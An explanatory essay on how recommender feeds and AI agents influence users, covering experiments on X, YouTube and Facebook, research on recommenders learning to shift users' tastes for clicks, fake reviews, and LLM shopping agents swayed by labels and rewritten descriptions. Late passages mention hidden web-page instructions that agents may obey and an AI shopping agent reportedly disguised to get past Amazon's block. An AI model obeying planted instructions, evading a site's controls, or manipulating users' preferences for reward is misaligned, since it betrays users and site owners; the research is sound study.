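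The ranked feed showed more conservative posts and far fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still reach them if they switched back to the chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues can't rule out another explanation, that people who had actively chosen a chronological feed differed from the rest in ways the survey didn't measure. The direction of the shift may also be specific to X in 2023. People will disagree about whether these changes of opinion were for the better, so evidence of influence isn't by itself evidence of harm. Neither switch changed affective polarisation or which party people identified with.

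### Reordering feeds to reduce hostility

A chronological feed is a rather crude alternative to engagement ranking because it changes everything at once. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) tested a change to hostile political posts only. During the 2024 presidential campaign, 1,256 people on X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as hatred of the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the researchers counted a post as hostile if it had at least four. About a tenth of the posts people saw were hostile by this standard.

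After three days with an unchanged feed, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added more for others. A week later, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and people who had seen more felt 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants said they hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X.

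The changes had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. If that holds in general, X could demote hostile political posts with little loss of engagement, and ranking by engagement would promote them mainly because they are political.

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer test with 9,386 people who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. Their browser extension applied one of five new rankings for up to six months around the same election, while a control group kept their ordinary feeds. One ranking promoted posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted insults and moral outrage. A third added news from credible outlets of varied political leanings. The last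 two replaced political posts, one with posts that challenged stereotypes of the two parties and the other with posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

On average, the five rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by 1.5 degrees on a 100-degree scale. Stray and colleagues compare this small change to reversing about two and a half years of rising polarisation. Still, a company could apply such a ranking to everyone and keep it running, and the effect might grow if writers found that insults were no longer rewarded. The extension also did not change the feeds in phone apps, where people do most of their scrolling.

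The new rankings reduced time on Facebook by about 22 seconds a day and on Reddit by 12, but increased time on X by 19. So engagement and the good of society need not always conflict, and X's own ranking apparently did not maximize the time these people spent on X.

But participants with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences on the services, mainly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. Adding news was one of the two most effective ways of reducing polarisation, but it worsened people's experiences by 0.068 standard deviations. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation by almost as much, with no significant decline in people's experiences. A feed can therefore be a little better for society but a little worse for the person reading it, and an agent that served only that person would not choose it.

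These rankings also reopen Maes's question of who defines "better". Stray and colleagues acknowledge that algorithms designed to change people's attitudes raise serious ethical and political questions. Their participants had agreed to take part in a study, but most users of a large platform would not have agreed to the changes in their feeds.

### Apps people wish nobody had

There is less evidence that ranking makes users unhappy. In the experiment by Piccardi and colleagues, people whose feeds contained fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale when asked in the feed, and their sadness nearly four points lower. The survey at the end showed no significant difference in their emotions. Gauthier and colleagues found that switching ranking on or off did not affect well-being, and Stray and colleagues also found no effect on it.

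These results count against the idea that ranked feeds make most people miserable. They are weaker evidence about whether the feeds serve people well, since someone can waste half an hour every evening without becoming noticeably less satisfied with life.

Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, ran experiments with American college students to measure what they would give up to keep an app or to be rid of it. The students' answers had financial consequences. According to a later account by The Hamilton Project, an economic policy programme at the Brookings Institution, students who used TikTok valued four weeks of access at $55 on average, which economists would normally take as the benefit they got from the app. But the same students would on average have paid $24 to have TikTok switched off for everyone on their campus, including themselves.

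Both answers make sense if being the only student without TikTok is the worst position. Students value having the app $55 more than being left out, and they value a campus without TikTok $24 more than having the app along with others. Being left out is therefore $79 worse for them than a campus without TikTok. Most of the $55 is the value of avoiding a loss that exists only because other students use the app. When fewer students on campus had TikTok, its value to each user fell to $39.

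Bursztyn and colleagues (2026), in *Product market traps in social media*, asked students why they used a product they would rather nobody had. They most often cited fear of missing out. *I'll pay money to get rid of social media*, a commentary on a 2024 version of the research, reports that 57% of students would prefer a world without TikTok and 58% a world without Instagram. Users would have paid about $6 on average to remove Instagram.

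The commentary blames addictive and coercive design, but the experiments do not isolate the effect of design. *How do social media platforms trap users in networks* (Donaldson, 2026) describes research at the University of New South Wales that reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that platforms can keep users without addicting them as long as leaving is worse than staying. A TikTok that showed videos in chronological order could trap students in the same way. The experimental results are therefore good evidence that people can use a service heavily without being glad it exists, but only weak evidence against ranking by engagement.

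They also describe a different problem from the one with the potato chips. A student could think carefully, decide to keep TikTok, and be right, because quitting alone would cost the student $55 while the rest of the campus kept using it. A perfectly loyal agent that understood the student's considered preferences would advise keeping it. Every other student's agent would advise the same, and the students would all stay on an app that many of them would pay to be rid of.

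## Did serving people's tastes end up changing them?

Most of the students who would pay to get rid of TikTok had presumably used it for years, so TikTok may have influenced what they now want from it. The early designers mostly treated a person's tastes as something for the agent to discover, though a few people in the 1990s also asked how the agent would affect those tastes.

### Tunnel vision

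Maes warned in the interview with Edge that a news agent could give its reader "tunnel vision". The agent supplies more of what the reader already likes, the selection narrows, and "in the end you read just one type of story".

One subject can fill most of a personalized newspaper even if the reader likes another almost as much and their tastes never change. Suppose a reader opens 50% of the sports articles they see and 40% of the science articles, and the agent divides each day's paper in proportion to what they opened the day before. If the two subjects start with equal space, the ratio of sport to science grows by a factor of 0.5/0.4, or 1.25, every day. After ten days it is 1.25¹⁰, or about 9.3, and sport fills about 90% of the paper.

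Maes's group built two versions of its newspaper agent. One showed only the articles it selected. The other kept the whole newspaper and highlighted the articles it predicted the reader would want, even those in small print deep inside. Maes preferred highlighting for news because readers would not miss the stories they cared about and could still come across others by chance.

Highlighting works well in a newspaper because a reader can glance through a hundred articles. YouTube has too many videos to show them all and highlight a few, so its recommender has to leave out nearly all of them.

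Maes did expect agents to make their users lose some skills. She adapted McLuhan's saying that every extension of ourselves is also an amputation, and gave the example of pocket calculators, which had made people forget their tricks for mental arithmetic. This was one reason she wanted people to keep choosing some of their own music and news. Losing a skill is different from a change in taste, but people who stop browsing for music have fewer chances to discover that they would now like something else.

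### Lanier's cartoon

Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, called the idea of intelligent agents "both wrong and evil" in his 1995 essay *Agents of Alienation*. He argued that an agent's model of its user is a cartoon, and that the user then sees a cartoon of the world through the agent. In his view, the model reinforces itself because the user can respond only to what the agent shows. In his example, an agent infers from a user's interest in Balinese ritual that the user likes travel, and recommends a travel game show.

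Lanier's main objection was that people would simplify themselves to suit the agent, in five steps:

1. A person defers to a program because it is supposed to be smart and autonomous.
2. The person starts to think of the computer as being like a person.
3. The person then starts to think of themselves as being like the computer.
4. They limit themselves to the categories and procedures in the software, without noticing what they have lost.
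5. If the software is an agent with a model of its user, they also limit their behaviour to what fits the model.

People do often defer to computers, but the third step is doubtful. Many people talk to their cars without coming to think of themselves as machines. Lanier calls the step "unavoidable psychological algebra" but offers no evidence for it.

People can adapt to a system even when they know it is crude. Lanier's *My Problem with Agents*, written for Wired, points out that many people already arrange their lives to look good in the databases that calculate credit ratings. Someone might take out an unnecessary credit card to improve their score because the score affects whether they can get a mortgage.

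People who make videos have much more reason to adapt to a recommender than viewers, who risk only some bad recommendations if they confuse it. YouTube's uploaders, for example, changed their thumbnails to suit its ranking. Lanier's argument therefore seems to apply better to the people whose work a recommender ranks than to the people who receive its recommendations.

In the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Lanier also argued that if judges start to fail, the computer may have become smarter or the humans may have become stupider, and the test can't show which. A recommender's accuracy is ambiguous in a similar way. If a program predicts someone's clicks better this year than last, it may have learned more about their tastes, or their tastes may have become simpler.

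Lanier reports that Negroponte called it "irresponsible" to make this case in public. In Lanier's account, people simplify themselves, and the agent gains nothing from it. Douglas Rushkoff, a writer on digital culture, came closer to naming a motive in *Will Software Agents Rob Us Of Our Identities* (1998), where he wrote that capitalism, acting through technology, tends to pull people in whatever direction "offers the fattest bottom line". This explains why a company might want to change its customers, but not how its software would learn to do so.

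### From the Daily Me to the filter bubble

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein treated Negroponte's Daily Me as a warning in the 2001 book *Republic.com*. Sunstein argued that a democracy needs its citizens to encounter subjects and opinions they would not have chosen, and to share some experiences. People who mostly hear from those who agree with them tend to develop more extreme versions of their opinions. Sunstein also argued that freedom is more than getting what one wants, because what people want depends partly on what they have had the chance to see. If so, a personal newspaper could satisfy its readers completely and still leave them less free.

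Sunstein was mainly concerned with people choosing to filter their own news. In *The Filter Bubble* (2011), the activist Eli Pariser described filtering that users had not chosen. He had noticed that links from conservative friends were disappearing from his Facebook feed, apparently because he clicked more often on links from liberal ones.

*Characterizing Abhorrent, Misinformative, and Mistargeted Content on YouTube* (2021) defines a filter bubble as the intellectual isolation that results when an algorithm guesses what a user would like to see. It also describes two early tests. One followed users of a film recommender and found that it exposed them to slightly narrower content, while the other, a study of Google News, found no strong evidence of a bubble. *Putting 'filter bubble' effects to the test* reports that, a decade after Pariser's book, the evidence challenged the assumption that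 recommenders mostly surround people with a single set of opinions.

These studies measured what people saw, not whether their tastes changed. A varied feed may change people's tastes a lot, while a narrow one may not change them at all, as with the reader whose newspaper filled up with sport.

### When changing the user pays

A recommender can have an incentive to change its user even if nobody at the company intends it. Suppose it will show someone one item now and one later. Item A has a 0.5 chance of a click and leaves the person's tastes as they were, so the later item will also have a 0.5 chance. Item B has only a 0.4 chance, but it gives the person a taste for something the service can supply well, so the later item will have a 0.8 chance. The expected numbers of clicks are:

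A: 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0

B: 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2

A one-step learner, which engineers train to get the most clicks from the next item, picks A. A two-step learner picks B. It doesn't need a concept of taste to do this, only to find that more clicks follow when it shows B. Suppose engineers count a later click as only a fraction *g* of a click now. B still scores higher if 0.4 + 0.8*g* is greater than 0.5 + 0.5*g*, that is, whenever *g* is above one-third. With nine later items instead of one, and all clicks counted equally, B gets 7.6 expected clicks and A gets 5.

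Changing someone's tastes is not wrong in itself. Good teachers also give students things they will enjoy less today for the sake of what they will enjoy next year. But the two-step learner gets the same 1.2 clicks whether item B is a person's first opera or first conspiracy theory, so the click total does not show whether the change was good for them.

A one-step learner can change people too. If item A also made people more anxious, the learner would still pick it for the 0.5 clicks. The anxiety would be a side effect that the learner's objective neither rewards nor penalizes.

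### Incentives that stay hidden

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a recommender only on the next click may not be enough to make it safe. They call an incentive hidden when a program could score better by doing something but behaves as if it could not. A change in the training method can then lead the program to act on the incentive, even if the scoring method stays the same.

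In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own past. Each round it cooperates or defects, and its reward also depends on what it did the round before:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point in the current round and loses a whole point in the next. A program that maximizes only its current-round score should therefore defect every time, and with ordinary training the programs almost always learned to do so.

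Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop. They trained many programs side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth, much as Sheth's Newt bred new profiles from successful ones. Many of the programs learned to cooperate, although each was still training only on the current round. Programs that had cooperated earlier collected higher rewards, so the outer loop was more likely to copy them.

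Krueger and colleagues found something similar in a toy news recommender. They assumed that showing people an article increases their interest in its topic, and that people use the service more when its top articles interest them. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. Because the simulation assumed that articles change interests, the result isn't evidence that they do so in real readers. It does suggest that if they do, the choice of training method can determine how much a recommender exploits the effect.

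The experiments also tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each program to a different copy of the environment so that it does not benefit from its own earlier choices. The remedy worked in the simple tests but not in the toy recommender.

A company could create an outer loop by accident. Its engineers might train every version of a recommender on the next click, but keep whichever version had the most active users after a year. If one version happened to make people easier to please, the engineers would tend to keep it.

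### Simulated voters

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) studied programs that are designed to learn, by trial and error, how to earn the most total reward over many steps. Kasirzadeh and Evans say that such a program exploits "user tampering" if, in at least one situation, its recommendation differs from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

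If item B did not change anyone's tastes, it would earn 0.4 clicks and then 0.5, and would lose to item A. The two-step learner picks B only because B changes the user, so the choice counts as tampering under the definition. The definition covers harmless changes as well as harmful ones, so recommending an opera for this reason would count just as much as recommending a conspiracy theory.

In a test of the idea, simulated users each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other article. Seeing articles from the opposing side made partisan users more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a 75% chance.

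The program learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the articles identifying which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which the user rarely clicked on, and in the second half it showed articles from the user's own side. This can easily produce more clicks than showing only the user's own side throughout. Thirty left-wing articles at a 40% click rate would get 12 clicks from the strong left user. If eight right-wing articles were enough to raise that rate to 75%, they would get 0.8 clicks and the remaining 22 left-wing articles would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3. The program mostly recommended centrist articles to centrist users, whom it could not polarise.

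In this simulation, seeing the other side makes people more partisan, whereas Sunstein and Pariser worried about people not seeing it. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the effect from research on real social media users but simplified it heavily. If the effect is common, a feed that carelessly follows Sunstein's advice could make people more partisan.

A much simpler program earned similar rewards by recommending at random for the first third of the articles and then sticking to whichever source had done best. Its random phase would also have polarised some users by chance. Deliberate tampering therefore brought little extra reward, yet the learning program ended up tampering again each time Kasirzadeh and Evans retrained it.

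### Measuring a change nobody asked for

Companies could try to predict such changes before they release a recommender. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed judging users' choices by three sets of tastes: the ones they have at the time, the ones they started with, and the ones they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. A recommender that does well only by the first standard may be changing users' tastes to fit what it recommends.

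They tried this on simulated users and gave each recommender a total score by each standard:

| Recommender | Tastes at the time | Tastes at the start | Tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement, but what its users ended up with had no value by their original tastes. The one-step recommender moved people's tastes in the same direction, but not as far. Training on all three scores kept tastes much closer to both reference points, but got about 30% less engagement than the long-term recommender.

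Carroll and colleagues say they designed their simulation so that a long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change users' tastes. The simulated users gradually adopted whichever tastes were convenient, and certain tastes made their choices more predictable, so the recommender benefited from steering them toward those tastes. Real people's tastes may be harder to change.

The reference points are also debatable. Someone who comes to love chess through a good recommendation has moved away from their original tastes, and might never have found the game at random. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will flag some harmless changes. They offer it as a cautious way to find changes worth investigating. Its advantage is that the company does not have to decide what people ought to like.

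The method could use records that companies already have. In simulations, a model using only what users were offered and what they chose estimated their tastes almost as well as a method with exact information about how those tastes changed. With real people, however, nobody can check the estimates against their true tastes.

### Are feeds making people predictable?

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who worked with Carroll on this study, argued in a statement to a US Senate forum that social media recommenders are already gradually altering people's preferences and personalities to make them "more predictable consumers of content" (*Written Statement of Stuart Russell*, 2023).

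In *Human Compatible*, Russell argues that a recommender that maximises clicks does better with predictable users. People with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the recommender learns to change users' minds. He includes the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the passage.

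According to the post, a sufficiently sophisticated system would do this, but it probably wasn't happening yet, because changing people is hard and a company can gain much more by showing them what they already like. The post also distinguishes changing what people want from giving them information. If a recommender introduces someone to a good cookery channel, that person may click on the channel's next ten videos because they have always liked cooking. This would look just like item B in the click records.

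Russell's argument also requires more than a recommender that maximises clicks. The incentive to change people appears only when training looks beyond the next click, or when something like an outer loop rewards long-term results. YouTube's 2016 system, which predicted the watch time from showing a single video, was close to a learner that looks only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube and Meta, among others, have worked on recommenders that use reinforcement learning, so the conditions for the incentive may now exist. But they also wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. Researchers had shown the effect only in simulations, though Russell described it as fact.

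### What YouTube recommends

The best evidence on whether real feeds make people's opinions more extreme comes from YouTube. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes filter bubbles, in which people get more of what they have already watched, from "rabbit holes", in which the videos also become more extreme. The writer Zeynep Tufekci had popularised the idea of rabbit holes in a 2018 New York Times article, where she reported that even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

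Researchers who audited YouTube's recommendations reached different conclusions. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users, items, and human-AI ecosystems* (2024) describes Ledwich and Zaitsev's study of 800 political channels, which found that recommendations favoured mainstream and politically neutral videos. It also describes an audit that found a filter bubble, especially for right-leaning users. When Haroon and colleagues had automated accounts follow one recommendation after another, the videos became only slightly more extreme on average.

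An audit of recommendations alone cannot show what people would have watched without them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this with automated viewers that copied real people. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel, deliberately including many who watched a lot of far-right content. For each person, four automated viewers watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations, with one choosing the top video in the sidebar, one a random video from the sidebar and one a random video from the homepage.

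On average, the automated viewers that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the real people had. The difference was small for people who watched centrist news and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, automated viewers with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations practically disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos but lasted longer on the homepage.

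This is strong evidence that YouTube was not pushing most people towards extremes in 2021 and 2022, the years the viewing histories cover. But YouTube had changed its recommender substantially in 2019, so the results provide little evidence about the system Tufekci had criticised.

These studies also provide less evidence about changes in taste than they might seem to. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the gap between what a person watched and what YouTube recommended as the person's own preference. If years of recommendations had already given someone a taste for far-right videos, the method would count that taste as their own. Experiments with automated viewers can't measure changes in taste either, because the programs have no tastes that recommendations could change.

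### What happened to real viewers

Liu and colleagues therefore ran four experiments with 8,883 people on a site they built to look like YouTube. In three of the experiments, people watched a video on gun control or the minimum wage and then chose what to watch next from four real YouTube recommendations, for up to five videos. Some people got two recommendations that agreed with the last video and two that disagreed, while others got three that agreed and one that disagreed.

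The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. They raised the share of liberal videos among those liberals chose by 6 percentage points, and lowered it among those conservatives chose by 12. People choosing at random would have shifted by about 12 points, so the change in which videos were offered could account for these effects.

Opinions hardly moved. Liu and colleagues measured them on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and most of the differences were too small to detect. The two exceptions were in one of the minimum wage experiments, where slanted recommendations made conservatives 0.03 more conservative and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. In the fourth experiment, where people watched a fixed series of videos on the minimum wage, a series that became steadily more extreme had no more effect than one that stayed the same.

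People watched for about 23 minutes on average, which is long for a persuasion experiment but very short compared with years of using YouTube. The results make large, immediate effects on most people unlikely, at least for these two issues. Liu and colleagues say they cannot rule out slow effects or effects on a small group of susceptible people. Even a shift of 0.03 would matter if it accumulated, but it might just as well fade within a day.

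The experiments also measured opinions, not tastes. Someone could finish one with the same view of the minimum wage but wanting more angry videos about it. Researchers could detect that change only by looking at what people chose later, when nobody was slanting their recommendations.

The experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues came closer to this, because switching on the ranking changed whom people followed and some of their opinions. That is evidence that a feed can have lasting effects on real people. It does not show that X's software had learned to change people because it was rewarded for doing so, or that people became easier to predict.

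A large platform could test Russell's claim by randomly assigning some users to a recommender trained on the next click and others to one trained on long-term engagement. After a year, it would show both groups the same random selection of items. If Russell is right, the second group's choices should be easier to predict. Companies already run long holdout tests, so they would mainly need to add a measure of how predictable users' choices are.

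## Who else would try to steer the agent?

People other than a recommender's owner can also gain from what it recommends. When an agent decides what someone reads or buys, anyone with something to sell has a reason to try to influence the agent, and may not need to persuade the person.

Lanier expected advertisers to try to steer the agent. "Agents of Alienation" predicted that advertising would become "the art of controlling agents, through bribing, hacking, whatever", with an arms race between advertising agencies and armoured agents. The Wired essay describes a gentler method, in which "counter-agent agencies" would learn how agents worked inside and use this to attract them, "like flowers wooing bees". Ordinary people would not have this information, so agents would pass them over and they would become invisible. Suppose a town has two piano teachers, and one pays a firm that has found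 out that agents favour listings with the word "certified". Parents who leave the choice to an agent will never hear of the other teacher, even if she teaches better.

### Praise for sale

Resnick and Varian saw a similar problem in recommenders that rely on other people's opinions. In their 1997 introduction to a group of articles on these systems, they pointed out that if anyone can contribute, sellers may produce "mountains of positive recommendations" for their own products and negative ones for their competitors'. They also noted that people who have set up a profile can easily use others' ratings without adding more of their own. A seller then needs fewer fake ratings, because there are fewer honest ones to outweigh.

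Ringo would have been easy to fool. In the earlier example, it predicted that Ann would give an album 5.1, based on a 6 from Ben and a 4 from Dee. Suppose the band's manager invents a listener who gives famous albums the same scores as Ann, for a correlation of 1, and gives the band's album 7. The prediction becomes:

(0.93 × 6 + 0.70 × 4 + 1 × 7) ÷ (0.93 + 0.70 + 1) ≈ 5.8

Ten such listeners would raise it to 6.7. The manager only needs to guess what fans of similar bands like, and can do that without seeing Ann's scores. Ringo's cut-off removed people whose tastes differed from Ann's, but it would have let in a profile made to imitate her tastes.

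Sellers did learn to do this. In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission brought its first case over fake paid reviews on an independent shopping site. It alleged that Cure Encapsulations had paid a website to post five-star Amazon reviews of its weight-loss supplement. According to the complaint, the company's owner said the product needed an average of 4.3 stars to sell.

In web search, the equivalent of a fake review is a fake link, because Google's ranking counts a link to a page as a sort of vote for it. The New York Times reported in February 2011 that the department store J.C. Penney had come first for months in searches for "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs", with the help of thousands of links on unrelated websites. The company dismissed its search consultants and said it had not authorised the links. Google moved J.C. Penney's pages far down the results.

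People can also make their posts rank higher without faking anything. After Facebook began to reward comments in 2018, the head of the online publisher BuzzFeed complained to the company that divisive posts were doing best and that his staff felt pressure to produce bad content. The Wall Street Journal found this in the documents leaked in 2021, along with a report by Facebook researchers on political parties in Europe. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the share of its posts that were negative rose from half to 80% after the change. The team may have wanted to blame Facebook for its own choices, and nobody seems to have checked the figures.

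Still, posts written to suit a ranking formula are harder to deal with than fake reviews. A company can delete a review by someone who never bought the product, but it can't remove a real politician's angry post as fake. These posts also affect people who don't use the ranking. A perfectly loyal agent that followed the Polish party for its user would find mostly attacks to choose from, because the party had written its posts for Facebook's formula.

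### The shops that shut out BargainFinder

Sellers who can't steer an agent can try to block it. Andersen Consulting launched BargainFinder in 1995. Given an album's name and artist, it looked up the price at several online CD shops. Some shops programmed their servers to refuse its connections.

Crowston and MacInnes (2001) explained this in *The Effects of Market-Enabling Internet Agents on Competition and Prices* with a simple game between a cheap shop and an expensive one. (Crowston had also co-written the 1988 paper containing the claim that computers have no interests of their own.) The table shows how each shop's profits change.

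| | Expensive shop accepts the agent | Expensive shop blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap shop accepts the agent | cheap +2, expensive −3 | cheap +1, expensive −2 |
| Cheap shop blocks it | cheap −1, expensive +2 | no change for either |

The cheap shop does better if it accepts the agent, whatever the expensive shop does. The expensive shop then loses 3 if it also accepts the agent and only 2 if it blocks it, so it blocks it. Blocking still loses it some customers, but fewer people will use an agent that leaves out part of the market. The numbers are only illustrative, but by this reasoning, expensive shops have a motive to act early. Crowston and MacInnes write that sellers who stand to lose from an agent should try to make it useless before it becomes popular.

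The shops had some reason to worry. Waldfogel and Chen (2003), in *Does Information Undermine Brand?*, followed the online shopping of more than 30,000 households in 1998 and 1999. People who started using price comparison sites shopped about a tenth less at a broad group of branded retailers. A shop that had spent money on knowledgeable reviews and quick delivery could also object that the comparison was unfair, because BargainFinder's list would show only that its CDs cost a dollar more.

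Shops can change an agent's advice without tampering with the agent, by blocking it. BargainFinder's users saw the lowest price among the shops that had let it in, which was not necessarily the lowest price available. Crowston and MacInnes list other ways to get the same result, such as redesigning pages so often that the agent can't read them. An online wine shop, Virtual Vineyards, reportedly gave its products unique names so that nobody could compare them.

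### Kasbah's honest hagglers

Maes's group tried a market in which both sides used agents. Chavez and Maes's *Kasbah* describes a 1996 prototype in which a seller gave an agent a desired price, a lowest acceptable price and a deadline. The agent started at the desired price and gradually lowered its price to reach the minimum on the last day. If a student wanted $100 for a bicycle, would take $50 and had ten days to sell it, the simplest kind of agent would ask $75 on the fifth day. Buying agents started low and raised their offers.

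Any agent could ask another for its current price, and the other always answered truthfully. In a version tested that October, a selling agent began by asking what the buyer's agent would pay, and charged that amount if it was above the seller's own price. Suppose the student's agent is ready to take $75 for the bicycle and the buyer's agent answers $90. The buyer then pays $90. A dishonest buying agent could answer $60, wait for the offer of $75 and save its owner $15.

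In the prototype, users had to choose one of Kasbah's standard agents, which did not lie. But Chavez and Maes could easily imagine "malicious and deceitful agents" in a later version, and thought that regulator agents might have to patrol the marketplace. They had not yet considered such problems in depth.

The October test also removed most of the risk of dealing with strangers. Chavez, Dreilinger and colleagues report in *A Real-Life Experiment in Creating an Agent Marketplace* that they gave about 200 people at a Media Lab event objects and toy money to trade for six hours. Offers were binding, and if only one party turned up to complete a deal, the organisers supplied the missing goods or money. The test showed that newcomers could understand and use such agents, but it provides no evidence about how the agents would have performed among cheats.

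Earlier trials had suggested that people were uncomfortable delegating a purchase to an agent they could not predict, so the researchers made the agents simpler. This was sensible, but it also made the agents easier for everyone else to predict. Every unsold object reached its lowest price at five o'clock, so a buyer who knew this could wait until a few minutes before then, at the risk of losing the object to someone else.

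Maes later considered whom an agent could trust. strategy+business' *Pattie Maes and Her Agents Provocateurs*, a profile from 2000, describes her third company, Open Ratings, which collected customers' ratings of business suppliers. A buyer could tell an agent to negotiate only with firms that had four stars. This would protect the agent from known cheats but give suppliers a new reason to seek fake ratings. Open Ratings meant to use feedback from actual customers, which at least makes ratings harder to fake.

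### What a shopping agent picks

Language models can now handle a whole purchase, from reading the shop's pages to paying. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) used a mock online shop to test what influences their choices. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each had to buy one of eight products, shown in two rows of four, for a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels to measure the effect of each.

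They assumed that a model gives each product *j* a score *U*ⱼ and picks it with probability:

*P*ⱼ = exp(*U*ⱼ) ÷ Σ exp(*U*ₖ)

where the sum covers all eight products. If a change adds *b* to the score of a product that had probability *p*, and the other scores stay the same, the new probability is *p*eᵇ ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*eᵇ). For Claude, the label "Overall Pick" adds 1.06. A product that Claude would have chosen 10% of the time therefore rises to 0.289 ÷ (0.9 + 0.289), or 24.3%.

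The table starts from the same 10% for every model. The last two rows apply the formula to the researchers' estimates.

| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Top row instead of bottom row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
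| Top row and "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

All three models were less likely to choose products labeled as advertisements, which is what a careful buyer might want. But sellers mostly pay for a sponsored listing to get near the top of the page, and with Claude and GPT-4.1 the better position helped a product far more than the label hurt it. The "Overall Pick" label had an even stronger effect on Gemini, where a product with the label could cost 138% more and be just as likely to sell. On a real site the shop awards such labels, which gives the shop a strong influence over an agent that is supposed to work for the customer.

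Telling the models to ignore position did little to help. The favored position also varied by model. GPT-4.1 chose products from the left-hand column more often, and Claude chose more from the two middle columns. Gemini favored the bottom row before an update and the top row after it. The exact figures are probably out of date for newer models, but an update could still stop a product from selling through no fault of the seller, who may never find out why.

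Allouah and colleagues then did what Lanier had expected counter-agent agencies to do. They gave a second model the sales figures and asked it to rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, without inventing features. Three-quarters of the rewrites made no significant difference. The others produced large gains even though the products themselves had not changed, including 21.8 percentage points for a mousepad sold to GPT-4.1 and 23.6 for a phone cover sold to Gemini.

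These agents had no information about the person they were shopping for, so they had little besides the page itself to base a choice on. People also tend to choose products near the top of a page. When the researchers told the models to prioritize price, the "Overall Pick" label affected their choices much less. An agent with detailed information about its user, as Maes intended, might be harder to sway.

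*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) used a simulation, built mainly at Microsoft, to study what happens when sellers have agents too. Customers' agents searched for restaurants and building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid. The best models came close to the best possible result for customers when search worked ideally, but did much worse as the number of businesses grew. All models strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so a quick reply was 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as better quality.

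A business could exploit this without lying, by answering before its competitors. The selling agents in Kasbah's October test were far less sophisticated, but before making an offer, they looked for the buyer who would pay the most.

Agents that read web pages also face the "hacking" on Lanier's list. A page can contain instructions that human visitors can't see but the agent can read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. BargainFinder could misread a price, but it could not mistake one for an instruction to buy something else.

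### Amazon and Perplexity

Amazon is now in the position of the CD shops. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon alleges that it put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that Perplexity got round the barrier within 24 hours. In a letter that October, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its agents and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued in November. In a reply quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Perplexity accused large corporations of using legal threats to "block innovation and make life worse for people".

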